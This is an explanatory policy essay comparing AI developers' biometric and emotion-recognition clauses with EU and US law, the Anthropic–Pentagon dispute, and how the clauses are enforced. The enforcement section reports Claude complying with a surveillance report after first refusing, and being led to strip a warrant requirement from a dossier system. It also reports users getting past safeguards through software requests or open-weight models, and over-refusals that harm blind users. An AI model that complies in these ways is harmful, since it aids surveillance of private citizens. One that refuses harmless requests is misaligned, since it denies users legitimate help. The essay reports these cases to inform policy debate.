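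Google's policy has no clause on emotions. Its rule on biometrics could still apply if a customer analysed faces or voices without legally required consent, and its rule against tracking people could apply to continuous monitoring. Meta's Llama policy doesn't mention emotions either, although an inference that someone is depressed could count as health information. It is unconfirmed whether Mistral or xAI restricts emotion recognition.

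### The evidence on faces and emotions

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, is the best-known scientific case against emotion recognition. It reviews research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People smiled when happy and scowled when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face alone. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. Even a system that detected every scowl would therefore miss most anger, and it would also flag people who were scowling because they were concentrating or had a stomach ache.

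The review clearly influenced the Act. Barrett and her colleagues identified three shortcomings in the research: limited reliability (people do not consistently show an emotion in the same way), lack of specificity (one expression can accompany several emotions) and limited generalisability (findings from one culture or situation may not apply in another). Recital 44 lists the same three as shortcomings of emotion recognition systems. The Commission also cites the review in a footnote to its discussion of accuracy.

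Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal issue, in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), that a test of six emotions and six standard faces does not cover everything expressions can reveal. People also use posture, voice and subtler expressions, such as an embarrassed smile, and a model that combined these signals might do better. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Barrett to claim that faces reveal nothing, though Barrett and her colleagues didn't claim that themselves.

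In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Cowen and others used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 facial expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sporting events. This is good evidence that expressions are not random, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the network learned from human raters' labels and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. Cowen later founded Hume AI, which sells software that measures emotional expression.

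Two 2025 studies of general-purpose models got very different results. *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions* used photographs of actors posing particular emotions, and the best models did about as well as people. *MME-Emotion* tested 20 models on more than 6,000 video clips across eight kinds of task, and the best scored only 39.3 per cent on recognition. Posed photographs are much easier because the actor is trying to make the emotion obvious. Newer models may score higher on both tests, but this would mostly show closer agreement with actors' instructions or observers' labels. An employer wants to know what a worker actually feels, which is harder to check.

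This evidence only partly supports the bans. It gives a strong reason not to discipline someone because software classified her face as angry. But it mainly concerns faces, so it gives less support for restricting analysis of written messages, where people often say how they feel. It also raises a question about the medical and safety exceptions, since an unreliable reading can do the most harm when someone's health depends on it. The Commission partly addresses this by requiring certified devices for therapeutic uses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses don't require evidence that an excepted tool works.

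The other reason for the ban would still apply if the models were more accurate. Software that correctly detected every moment of resentment would give an employer more power over its staff, and workers would have to control their feelings as well as their conduct.

### Four products under the clauses

#### A call-centre tone monitor

Suppose a company wants to detect anger in the voices on its support calls and alert supervisors. The Commission allows it to monitor callers, for instance to help staff cope with difficult callers, but not employees. Because both voices are on the same call, the company has to separate them and avoid rating its staff.

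The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training, provided that the results don't reach human resources or affect promotion. OpenAI's clause has no such exception. It forbids rating employees' emotions but probably allows rating those of someone who calls from home.

Anthropic's clause covers both employees and callers but exempts analysis that people have agreed to. A call centre in Texas with signed consent from its staff therefore has an argument under Anthropic's policy that it lacks under OpenAI's. The argument is weaker if staff would lose their jobs for refusing. A recorded message that the call "may be monitored" doesn't clearly tell callers that software will judge their mood, let alone obtain their agreement.

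If the monitor used transcripts instead of recordings, Article 5(1)(f) would not apply, but both policies still might. If the company then used the results to evaluate employees, Anthropic would also require it to have a qualified person review the assessment and to tell the employees about the AI.

Even a fairly accurate monitor could treat staff unfairly. Suppose employees are angry in 20 of 1,000 calls, and the software detects 80 per cent of those cases but also flags 5 per cent of the others:

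0.80 × 20 = 16 correct alerts

0.05 × 980 = 49 false alerts

Only 16 of the 65 alerts would be correct, so a supervisor who trusted them would reprimand about three calm employees for every angry one.

#### A driver drowsiness alarm

An alarm that monitors a lorry driver's eyelids for signs of fatigue is outside Article 5(1)(f) because fatigue is not an emotion, so it doesn't need the safety exception. OpenAI and Anthropic don't define emotion in their policies, but few people would call drowsiness one, and both policies allow safety uses anyway.

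If the system also detects road rage, the haulage company would have to rely on the safety exception, because anger is an emotion and the lorry is a workplace. It has a good case if an alert could prevent a crash and no simpler method would work. It would lose that justification if it kept the data to decide which drivers to promote.

When a model's outputs control a vehicle without human approval, such as by braking the lorry, Anthropic also requires a qualified person who can observe the equipment and stop it at any time. A driver who is falling asleep can't do this reliably, so someone else would probably need to supervise.

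#### A companion chatbot that adapts to mood

Article 5(1)(f) doesn't apply to a companion app that changes its tone when a lonely man seems sad, because he isn't using it at work or in education. If he types, the app also has no biometric data to analyse, but if it analyses his voice, it would normally be a high-risk system. The Commission adds that commercial emotion recognition can still breach the Act's bans on harmful manipulation, for example if the app exploited his loneliness to sell him things and caused him significant harm.

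OpenAI's emotion clause doesn't cover the app either. The wording of Anthropic's does, but the exemption for "consumer apps where a user has opted in" probably applies. The developer would be wise to explain the mood feature when the user signs up, since choosing to chat may not count as agreeing to emotion recognition. Under the June 2024 clause, the user's agreement would have made no difference.

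Anthropic's clause makes more sense as a rule about systems whose purpose is to detect emotions than it does read literally. A literal reading would cause problems even for ordinary chatbots, because a model that answers a grieving user gently has, in some sense, inferred an emotion, and Anthropic presumably doesn't want Claude to ignore grief. Diagnosing depression is different, because Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis before the user receives it.

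#### A tutor that detects boredom

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans a maths tutoring program that uses a student's laptop camera to detect boredom and switch exercises, if her school requires the program. The European Commission specifically includes software that an institution uses to infer students' interest and attention. The ban doesn't apply to a language app that does the same thing if the student chooses it at home, with no institution involved.

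OpenAI may be stricter than the Act about using the app at home. Its policy refers to "educational settings", which could include a bedroom where a child is doing lessons, while the Act refers to "education institutions". OpenAI hasn't explained whether it meant to go further. The exception for medical or safety reasons wouldn't cover the app, because better learning is not in itself such a reason.

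Anthropic's policy allows an adult learner to opt in to emotion recognition. It doesn't specify whether a parent can agree for a child, and a pupil whose school requires the tutor has little choice. A developer could avoid most of these problems by having the tutor respond to the pupil's answers instead of her face. Three wrong answers in a row are a reason to change the exercise whether she is bored, confused or tired.

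## Exceptions for police, military and intelligence customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to make exceptions for government customers, so a police force or defence ministry may get different terms on biometric uses. A police officer who opens an ordinary account with an AI developer must follow the same biometric clauses as everyone else. Legal exceptions for governments cover different customers and uses from the developers' exceptions. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and in November the two sides were still in court over the consequences.

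### What the law exempts

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) exempts contractors working for state or local government. A contractor that computes face templates for the Chicago police, for example, needs no written release from the people it scans. The exemption does not mention federal agencies, so a contractor for the FBI would need another defence.

The EU AI Act's exemption depends on a system's purpose. It covers military and national security work but not policing. An intelligence service could therefore run a live face recognition system for national security, but the police would need a judge's permission to use the same system.

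Neither exemption entitles an agency to a developer's services. An army exempt from the AI Act still has to accept its supplier's terms or negotiate different ones.

### Anthropic's tailored contracts

By default, Anthropic restricts facial recognition in police investigations and forbids customers to use Claude to "make or suggest decisions" about whom to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence. Human review does not make such a use acceptable, although it would for a hiring decision. A detective who asked Claude which of ten face-search results to pursue would breach the policy even if she checked the answer herself. The AI Act is more lenient on this point, since police may act on a match as long as they do not rely on it alone. Police may still use Claude for legal research and analysis.

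Under its usage policy, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to the public mission and legal authorities of "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The policy does not specify which governments qualify or whether any biometric clause is non-negotiable. It has no similar provision for private companies.

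One set of tailored terms became public through litigation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude as of January 2026. The policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Whether it kept the ban on facial recognition is unconfirmed. If it did not, an analyst could have used Claude to help identify a person in a photograph, since identifying one person is hard to describe as mass surveillance.

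The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon through their platforms had agreed to these terms. Tailored terms can therefore also cover private firms working for the government customer.

Changing a customer's contract does not automatically change how the model responds. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Defence and intelligence agencies can use Claude Gov, a separate set of models. Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. The court found that the limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

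### OpenAI's approvals

OpenAI forbids customers from using its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Its earlier policy already required approval for national security work. The revision announced on 21 October 2026 also set out approval requirements for law enforcement and incorporated the company's existing principles for national security partnerships. An approval covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI has reviewed, and may come with written terms.

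Read literally, OpenAI's rule on law enforcement use covers even an officer who asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in a burglary report. Anthropic would have no obvious objection to the same request. But OpenAI's restrictions on customers it has approved may be looser than Anthropic's published ones. OpenAI allows AI to contribute to high-stakes police decisions if a person reviews them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI can approve an exception to its biometric clauses. The policy introduces them with the words "you may never use our services for". OpenAI later says it may grant exceptions to "certain restrictions" for otherwise prohibited uses, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as an example. These exceptions can probably cover the biometric clauses, since OpenAI does not exclude them and every prohibition in the policy is absolute until someone makes an exception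 to it. But a member of the public who read "never" would reasonably expect no exceptions, so OpenAI should state which restrictions it will not waive.

OpenAI does set an outer limit. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI rules out support for mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as a government's use of AI on people within its jurisdiction for any of four purposes:

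- "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring";
- inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them;
- retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights;
- fabricating or manipulating evidence.

The principles do not mention facial recognition. The first item depends heavily on who has authorised the monitoring. A city that scanned every face in its underground stations under a statute with some limits could argue that the scanning was authorised and constrained, even though it affected millions of people. The second item is also weaker than OpenAI's ordinary clause, which forbids inferring sensitive attributes whether or not this harms anyone. An approved agency might therefore be able to infer people's religion from their faces and record it, if it did not use the records against them.

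OpenAI's principles on decisions about individuals are close to the AI Act. OpenAI will not support automated determinations that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention, so a face match could not trigger an arrest on its own. The principles also require human judgment to be meaningful in practice, and review by an officer who approves a hundred matches an hour might not meet that requirement.

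### Microsoft's rule for US police

In 2024 Microsoft took a different approach for its Azure OpenAI Service by writing restrictions specifically for police. It prohibited facial recognition "by or for" a police department in the United States, Biometric Update reported. A separate rule prohibited police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft had earlier refused a California police force's request for this kind of system.

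TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* noted that the wording seemed to let police outside the United States use fixed cameras and search footage later at the station. Microsoft declined to explain why it had revised the policy. The distinction between mobile and fixed cameras has some basis, because an officer whose body camera reports a match may have seconds to decide whether to draw a weapon. But a fixed camera can scan far more people, and a wrong match from one can also send armed officers after someone.

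The US ban might not cover some agencies that look for suspects, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a federal agency that few people would call a police department. It is unconfirmed whether the police restrictions in Microsoft's current code match the 2024 wording.

### Three government uses compared

The table shows how the law and the developers' default rules treat three uses. The Microsoft column covers only its 2024 police rules.

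| Use | Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor builds a searchable database of suspects' faces for the Chicago police | BIPA does not apply | Forbidden without a tailored contract | Needs approval and an exception to the database clause | Forbidden |
| French police search live footage from a station's fixed cameras for a murder suspect, with a judge's authorisation | The AI Act allows it, if French law does | Forbidden without a tailored contract | Needs approval and an exception to the live identification clause | Apparently allowed |
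| A European army runs live face recognition from its vehicles, solely for defence | The AI Act does not apply | Forbidden without a tailored contract | Needs approval and an exception to the live identification clause | Not covered, because the army is not doing police work |

The Chicago contractor's work for the police exempts it from BIPA but brings it under Microsoft's ban. The policies are stricter than the law in this case, and they would also stop the French police from running a search that a judge had approved.

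A tailored contract can remove the developer's restriction but not the legal one. If Anthropic gave the French police a contract that allowed live identification, they would still need the judge's authorisation and a national law permitting the search. The army and the Chicago contractor face no such legal restriction under the AI Act or BIPA. Other laws may still restrict them, but the developer's decision to grant an exception matters much more for them than for the police.

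### The complaints of 2025

The first public dispute over these clauses involved law enforcement rather than the military. KnowTechie's *Anthropic says no to AI surveillance in Trump's America* relayed a Semafor report that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. One administration official complained that the policy "makes a moral judgment" about how law enforcement operates. Price was not the obstacle, since Anthropic was offering Claude to the federal government for $1 at the time.

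The article contrasted Anthropic's rules with OpenAI's, which then restricted only "unauthorized" monitoring and so might have allowed monitoring that the law permits. The policies did differ in this way, and the difference anticipated the following year's argument. The evidence about the agencies is thinner, consisting of second-hand accounts of their frustration. There is no public record of a specific search or investigation that Anthropic's policy prevented.

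### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, the restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

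In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one policy reason and one reliability reason for the surveillance limit. He argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A supplier is better placed than its customer to judge the reliability of its product.

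On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers and would never let them hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

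Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both claimed to oppose the practice in dispute. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The clause would not have restricted the Pentagon if both sides had agreed on what it covered, so the disagreement seems to have been about who decides what counts as mass surveillance when the law is unclear. For example, an agency that matched millions of publicly posted photographs against driving licence pictures might consider this a lawful search of records it already held,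 while Anthropic might consider it a breach of the clause.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

During the dispute, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three limits, including "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance". OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies.

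But the contract also contains the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working with the Pentagon on additions. Townhall, relaying Business Insider, quoted the proposed wording, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals".

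The proposed wording is narrower than OpenAI's later principles in two ways. "US persons" is a legal term that generally covers citizens and permanent residents, so a tourist in Chicago may not be protected, whereas the principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction. The word "intentionally" could also leave out Americans whose faces appear in footage the military collected while watching someone else. But the wording is not limited to mass surveillance, so it could cover surveillance of a single American.

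Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the agreement, argues that a promise to follow the law gives little protection because the laws on domestic surveillance have wide loopholes and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. OpenAI's head of national security had said that the company meant the law as it stood when the contract was signed, but according to the post, a court probably would not read the contract that way. OpenAI has since said in *Government national security partnerships* that its principles apply to its existing Pentagon work as well as to future police partnerships, but one party's announcement does not amend a contract.

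### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it a risk under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a procurement statute about the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the surveillance limit was in force, and it kept negotiating with the company after calling it a risk. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

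On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product and, in the majority's view, does not require malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. They attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations and found no causal link to Anthropic's public statements.

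The second ruling matters more for usage policies. Under its reasoning, a developer that insists on a surveillance clause may lose more than the contract in question, because the Pentagon can also tell other contractors to stop using the developer's product in their military work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its requirements. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes, however, that contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer directs them to in writing, and that Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation.

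On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. The court appears not to have decided by early December.

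Neither court has ruled on whether the surveillance clause was justified. Lin wrote in her March order, republished as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that this public policy question was not for her court to answer.

### Who should set the limits

The first argument for the government is accountability, because voters can remove a president or legislature that abuses surveillance but not the board of an AI company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product on which operations depend. A commander can't rely on a tool if its maker might dispute, halfway through an investigation, whether a search is allowed.

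OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It states in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. But it refuses to support some uses, so in practice it also claims a role in those decisions.

Suppliers answer that they are refusing to sell something, which companies do all the time, and that the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth's remark about other vendors supports them. Their argument gets weaker as more developers adopt the same limit, because if no leading developer will serve the government, the refusals are in effect a veto. OpenAI claims several other leading developers generally share its limits.

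The better argument for suppliers is that a use can be lawful without any legislature having approved it. European legislators debated police searches of live footage for suspects under Article 5(1)(h), set conditions for them and required a judge's approval. A developer that refuses such a search is substituting its own judgment for theirs and should have a good reason, such as doubts about whether its model is accurate enough. Many uses of face recognition by American agencies are lawful only because Congress has not prohibited them, so a developer that refuses them is not overriding a democratic decision.

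A developer's refusal to support mass surveillance is still a poor substitute for a law. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects to leaving people's exposure to surveillance to "closed-door contract negotiations" between the military and an AI company, and blames Congress for failing to legislate. A statute would bind every supplier and outlast a change of chief executive. Until there is one, a developer's refusal can at least prevent its own model from making mass surveillance cheaper.

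### Exceptions that outsiders cannot check

Developers usually do not publish the exceptions they grant. The terms that applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude became public in detail because Anthropic sued, and OpenAI has released only selected wording from its own agreement. Someone whose face police have scanned using an AI model can read the developer's public policy but cannot find out whether the developer waived it.

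OpenAI expects its approvals to create a body of precedent, which it compares to "case law". Unlike courts, which publish their decisions, OpenAI promises to share this precedent only within the company and to announce any resulting changes to its principles. If OpenAI stretched the meaning of "unconstrained" monitoring in one approval, that decision could therefore guide later ones without anyone outside the company knowing.

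Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, since publishing an intelligence agency's methods would help the people it is watching. These reasons do not justify withholding everything, because a developer could publish the type of agency, the clause it waived and the conditions it imposed without naming a target or an operation. If the customer is an ordinary police force that uses face recognition on the public, the developer could usually name the force as well.

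## How the clauses are enforced, and what remedy the scanned person has

Developers enforce their biometric clauses by monitoring how customers use their models and closing accounts that violate them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but it has not published how many of those bans concerned biometrics. A ban does not delete face templates already stored on the customer's own computers. The person scanned usually needs a court or a regulator to get those deleted.

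### From detection to a ban

OpenAI used to vet applications in advance. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and that November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It has since relied on automated and manual monitoring. Under the old system, a reviewer could ask a face recognition company about consent before it scanned anyone, but with monitoring, OpenAI can catch the company only after it has started work.

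Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations. If Anthropic suspects one, it may warn the customer, slow down or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access. The policy does not require it to confirm the violation or warn the customer first. In some fields, customers whose legitimate work triggers the automatic blocks can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for biometrics.

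Automated detection works well when a computer can recognise the forbidden material. Anthropic, for example, checks uploaded images against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. A face database has no such fingerprint, because the code that builds it may look like any other code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as modifying code or translating a text, that could be innocent or abusive. The company therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request separately. This approach is more likely to catch a team that works on a surveillance system for months than a landlord who asks for one script.

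Both companies let customers appeal. OpenAI also offers a way to report misuse, which someone outside the company may be able to use, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its policy to tell that person what it decided.

### The published figures

The table compares the latest figures, from the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, with those from the January 2026 edition.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
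|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and the company has not explained why. The totals include bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude, so the increase may have little to do with harmful uses. The totals also count accounts rather than people, and one man in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts.

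The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them. The percentages are approximate because some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period.

Neither edition breaks the bans down by type of misuse, so readers cannot tell how often Anthropic enforced its biometric clauses. The company sorts some of its enforcement data by subject. It publishes the number of reports it makes about child sexual abuse, and has separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A similar count for surveillance and biometric misuse would not reveal how the company detects such misuse. Anthropic also reports on certain features of Claude.ai under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it is unconfirmed whether those reports count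 biometric misuse separately.

OpenAI says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or groups of connected accounts, between February 2024 and October 2025. That total covers scams, hacking and propaganda as well as surveillance.

### Accounts banned over surveillance tools

The developers' threat reports give more detail about individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case closest to biometric identification, which comes from Mali. A consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design and build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360, which covered roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Its features included recognising a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and matching people against the national biometric civil registry. The consultant also had Claude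 remove a warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number.

Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended his use of Claude for engineering. The platform kept working because the intelligence service had installed it on its own computers with a different AI model. Neither Illinois's biometric law nor the EU AI Act applies to a Malian agency's work in Mali. Anthropic's policy did apply because the consultant had a Claude account, but it gave the company no power over the finished system.

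In another case, Anthropic acted earlier, while the platform was still a pilot. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, partly because the activity resembled a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had exposed in 2023. Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the platform's later stages against real targets.

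The S2T platform inferred people's political leanings from their posts. Neither Anthropic's clause on biometric categorisation nor the similar ban in the AI Act would cover this, because both are limited to inferences from biometric data. Anthropic relied instead on its broader rules against surveillance and fake accounts.

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two units it linked to Iranian security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other used Claude to build a browser extension that collected the identities of social media users. According to Anthropic, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but the company's safeguards let through many requests for the software. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to help with a police report but later complied, and the report named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as close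 monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked uniformly.

OpenAI's cases are similar but mostly involve plans, not working systems. In February 2025 it banned accounts in a case it called Peer Review. eWeek reported that the operators had used its models to write something like sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media for protests. Later that year OpenAI banned a user who was probably connected to a Chinese government entity. The user wanted a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records, but the user didn't ask ChatGPT to build it.

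OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a third case. Accounts that were later banned asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but did not suggest how to collect it.

The companies reveal little about how they first noticed these users. Anthropic mentions internal investigations and, in two of the Chinese cases, a shared internet connection point. Some users gave themselves away, including one who told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour exposed previously unknown links between operations. The two companies also exchange information, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic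 to a propaganda account in Kenya.

None of these surveillance cases involved a tool for matching faces, but this is weak evidence that customers obey the face recognition clauses. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and new, and a gym secretly making face templates of its members would be neither. The companies also didn't rely on their biometric clauses. OpenAI said the Chinese accounts violated its policies on national security uses, and Anthropic cited non-consensual surveillance and profiling.

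### When a model refuses to name a face

A model can also refuse a request without anyone reviewing the account. OpenAI's caution about faces dates from 2023, when it was preparing to let GPT-4 accept images. Its policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal told The New York Times that the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. According to Biometric Update, GPT-4, unlike Clearview, did not match faces against images from across the internet.

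OpenAI held the feature back partly because of consent laws. It was also concerned that the model might say something inappropriate about a person's gender or emotional state. The model might also invent a name, which would be like a false match from a face recognition system, except that the operator would have no threshold to adjust. OpenAI had already found gender and age bias in CLIP, an earlier vision model, which suggested that CLIP was unsuitable for facial recognition.

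A model that can't check consent may refuse to name a user's friends even though they have all agreed. The same model might still write the software for a secret face database, because no face appears in that conversation. Claude showed a similar weakness in the Iranian cases, where it refused openly abusive requests more reliably than requests for code.

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. It is unconfirmed whether current cards measure how often a model refuses to name people from their faces. A refusal rate alone would not be very informative, because a model that refused to discuss any photograph of a person would score 100 per cent. A better test would also count how often the model refuses harmless requests, such as describing what someone is wearing.

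Unnecessary refusals can harm blind users most. Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand, had early access to GPT-4's image feature through Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. A blind user who receives a wedding photograph wants to know whether it shows his daughter, and "two women embracing" doesn't tell him. Microsoft went further than refusing to identify people in an early version of its Bing chatbot, which automatically blurred faces. Blurring makes it harder to name people, but it can also prevent the chatbot from telling a blind user that someone is smiling.

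Refusing is still a sensible default for photographs of strangers, because naming them can help a stalker or, if the name is wrong, send an angry crowd to an innocent person's door. The case for refusing is much weaker when a user wants help recognising relatives who have agreed to it. A developer could allow this with a separate feature that stores face templates only of people who have enrolled themselves, though OpenAI's ban on live identification in public spaces would limit where the user could use it.

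### How business customers pass the clauses on

A business that builds a model into its product can lose its account over what its users do, so it has a reason to restrict them.

GitLab has openly adapted its policy for AI features to its suppliers' rules, a change Chen recorded in *Update AUP to reflect new vendor usage policies*. GitLab doesn't name the suppliers, but its list of forbidden uses includes "facial recognition databases without data subject consent", which is OpenAI's exact phrase. The list also includes biometric categorisation, with the traits in the order that Anthropic and the AI Act use. A restriction that EU lawmakers wrote for AI systems in Europe may therefore apply to a programmer in Brazil through two American companies.

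Copied clauses can go out of date, however. GitLab's revised list forbids systems that "infer people's emotions" and has no medical or safety exception. Anthropic's clause of June 2024 was similar, but its current clause has both exceptions. Unless GitLab has updated its list since, a hospital's developers could break GitLab's rule with a project that Anthropic would allow.

Databricks, a data storage and analysis company, has a copy of OpenAI's late-2025 policy in its documentation. That version required approval for national security and intelligence work but not for law enforcement. A police contractor who read only the copy would not learn that OpenAI now requires approval for law enforcement too.

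Passing on the clauses works only if the business also enforces them. OpenAI provides moderation tools to help, but a company that sells a general programming assistant would find it as hard as OpenAI does to tell a secret face database from an ordinary one.

### What a licence can do after a download

Developers lose most of their means of enforcement when they release a model's weights. They have no account to slow down or close, and they can't retrain the copies that people have already downloaded.

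If a company breaches a licence that includes a usage policy, the developer can try to end the company's permission to use the model, or sue. This threat matters to an established business that wants to sell its product openly, keep its investors and pass a customer's legal checks, but much less to an anonymous user or a foreign intelligence service. The developer must first learn of the breach, usually from a journalist, a former employee or the product's own advertising.

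Some developers release models under permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, which list no forbidden uses. Someone who builds a face database with one of these models breaches no biometric clause, although the law still applies.

There is some evidence that people who lose access to a hosted model switch to a downloadable one. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that the company had seen this happen when its safeguards or enforcement caused users too much trouble. OpenAI reported that China's online influence operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models run locally. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell access to hosted models, but the Malian platform is a concrete example.

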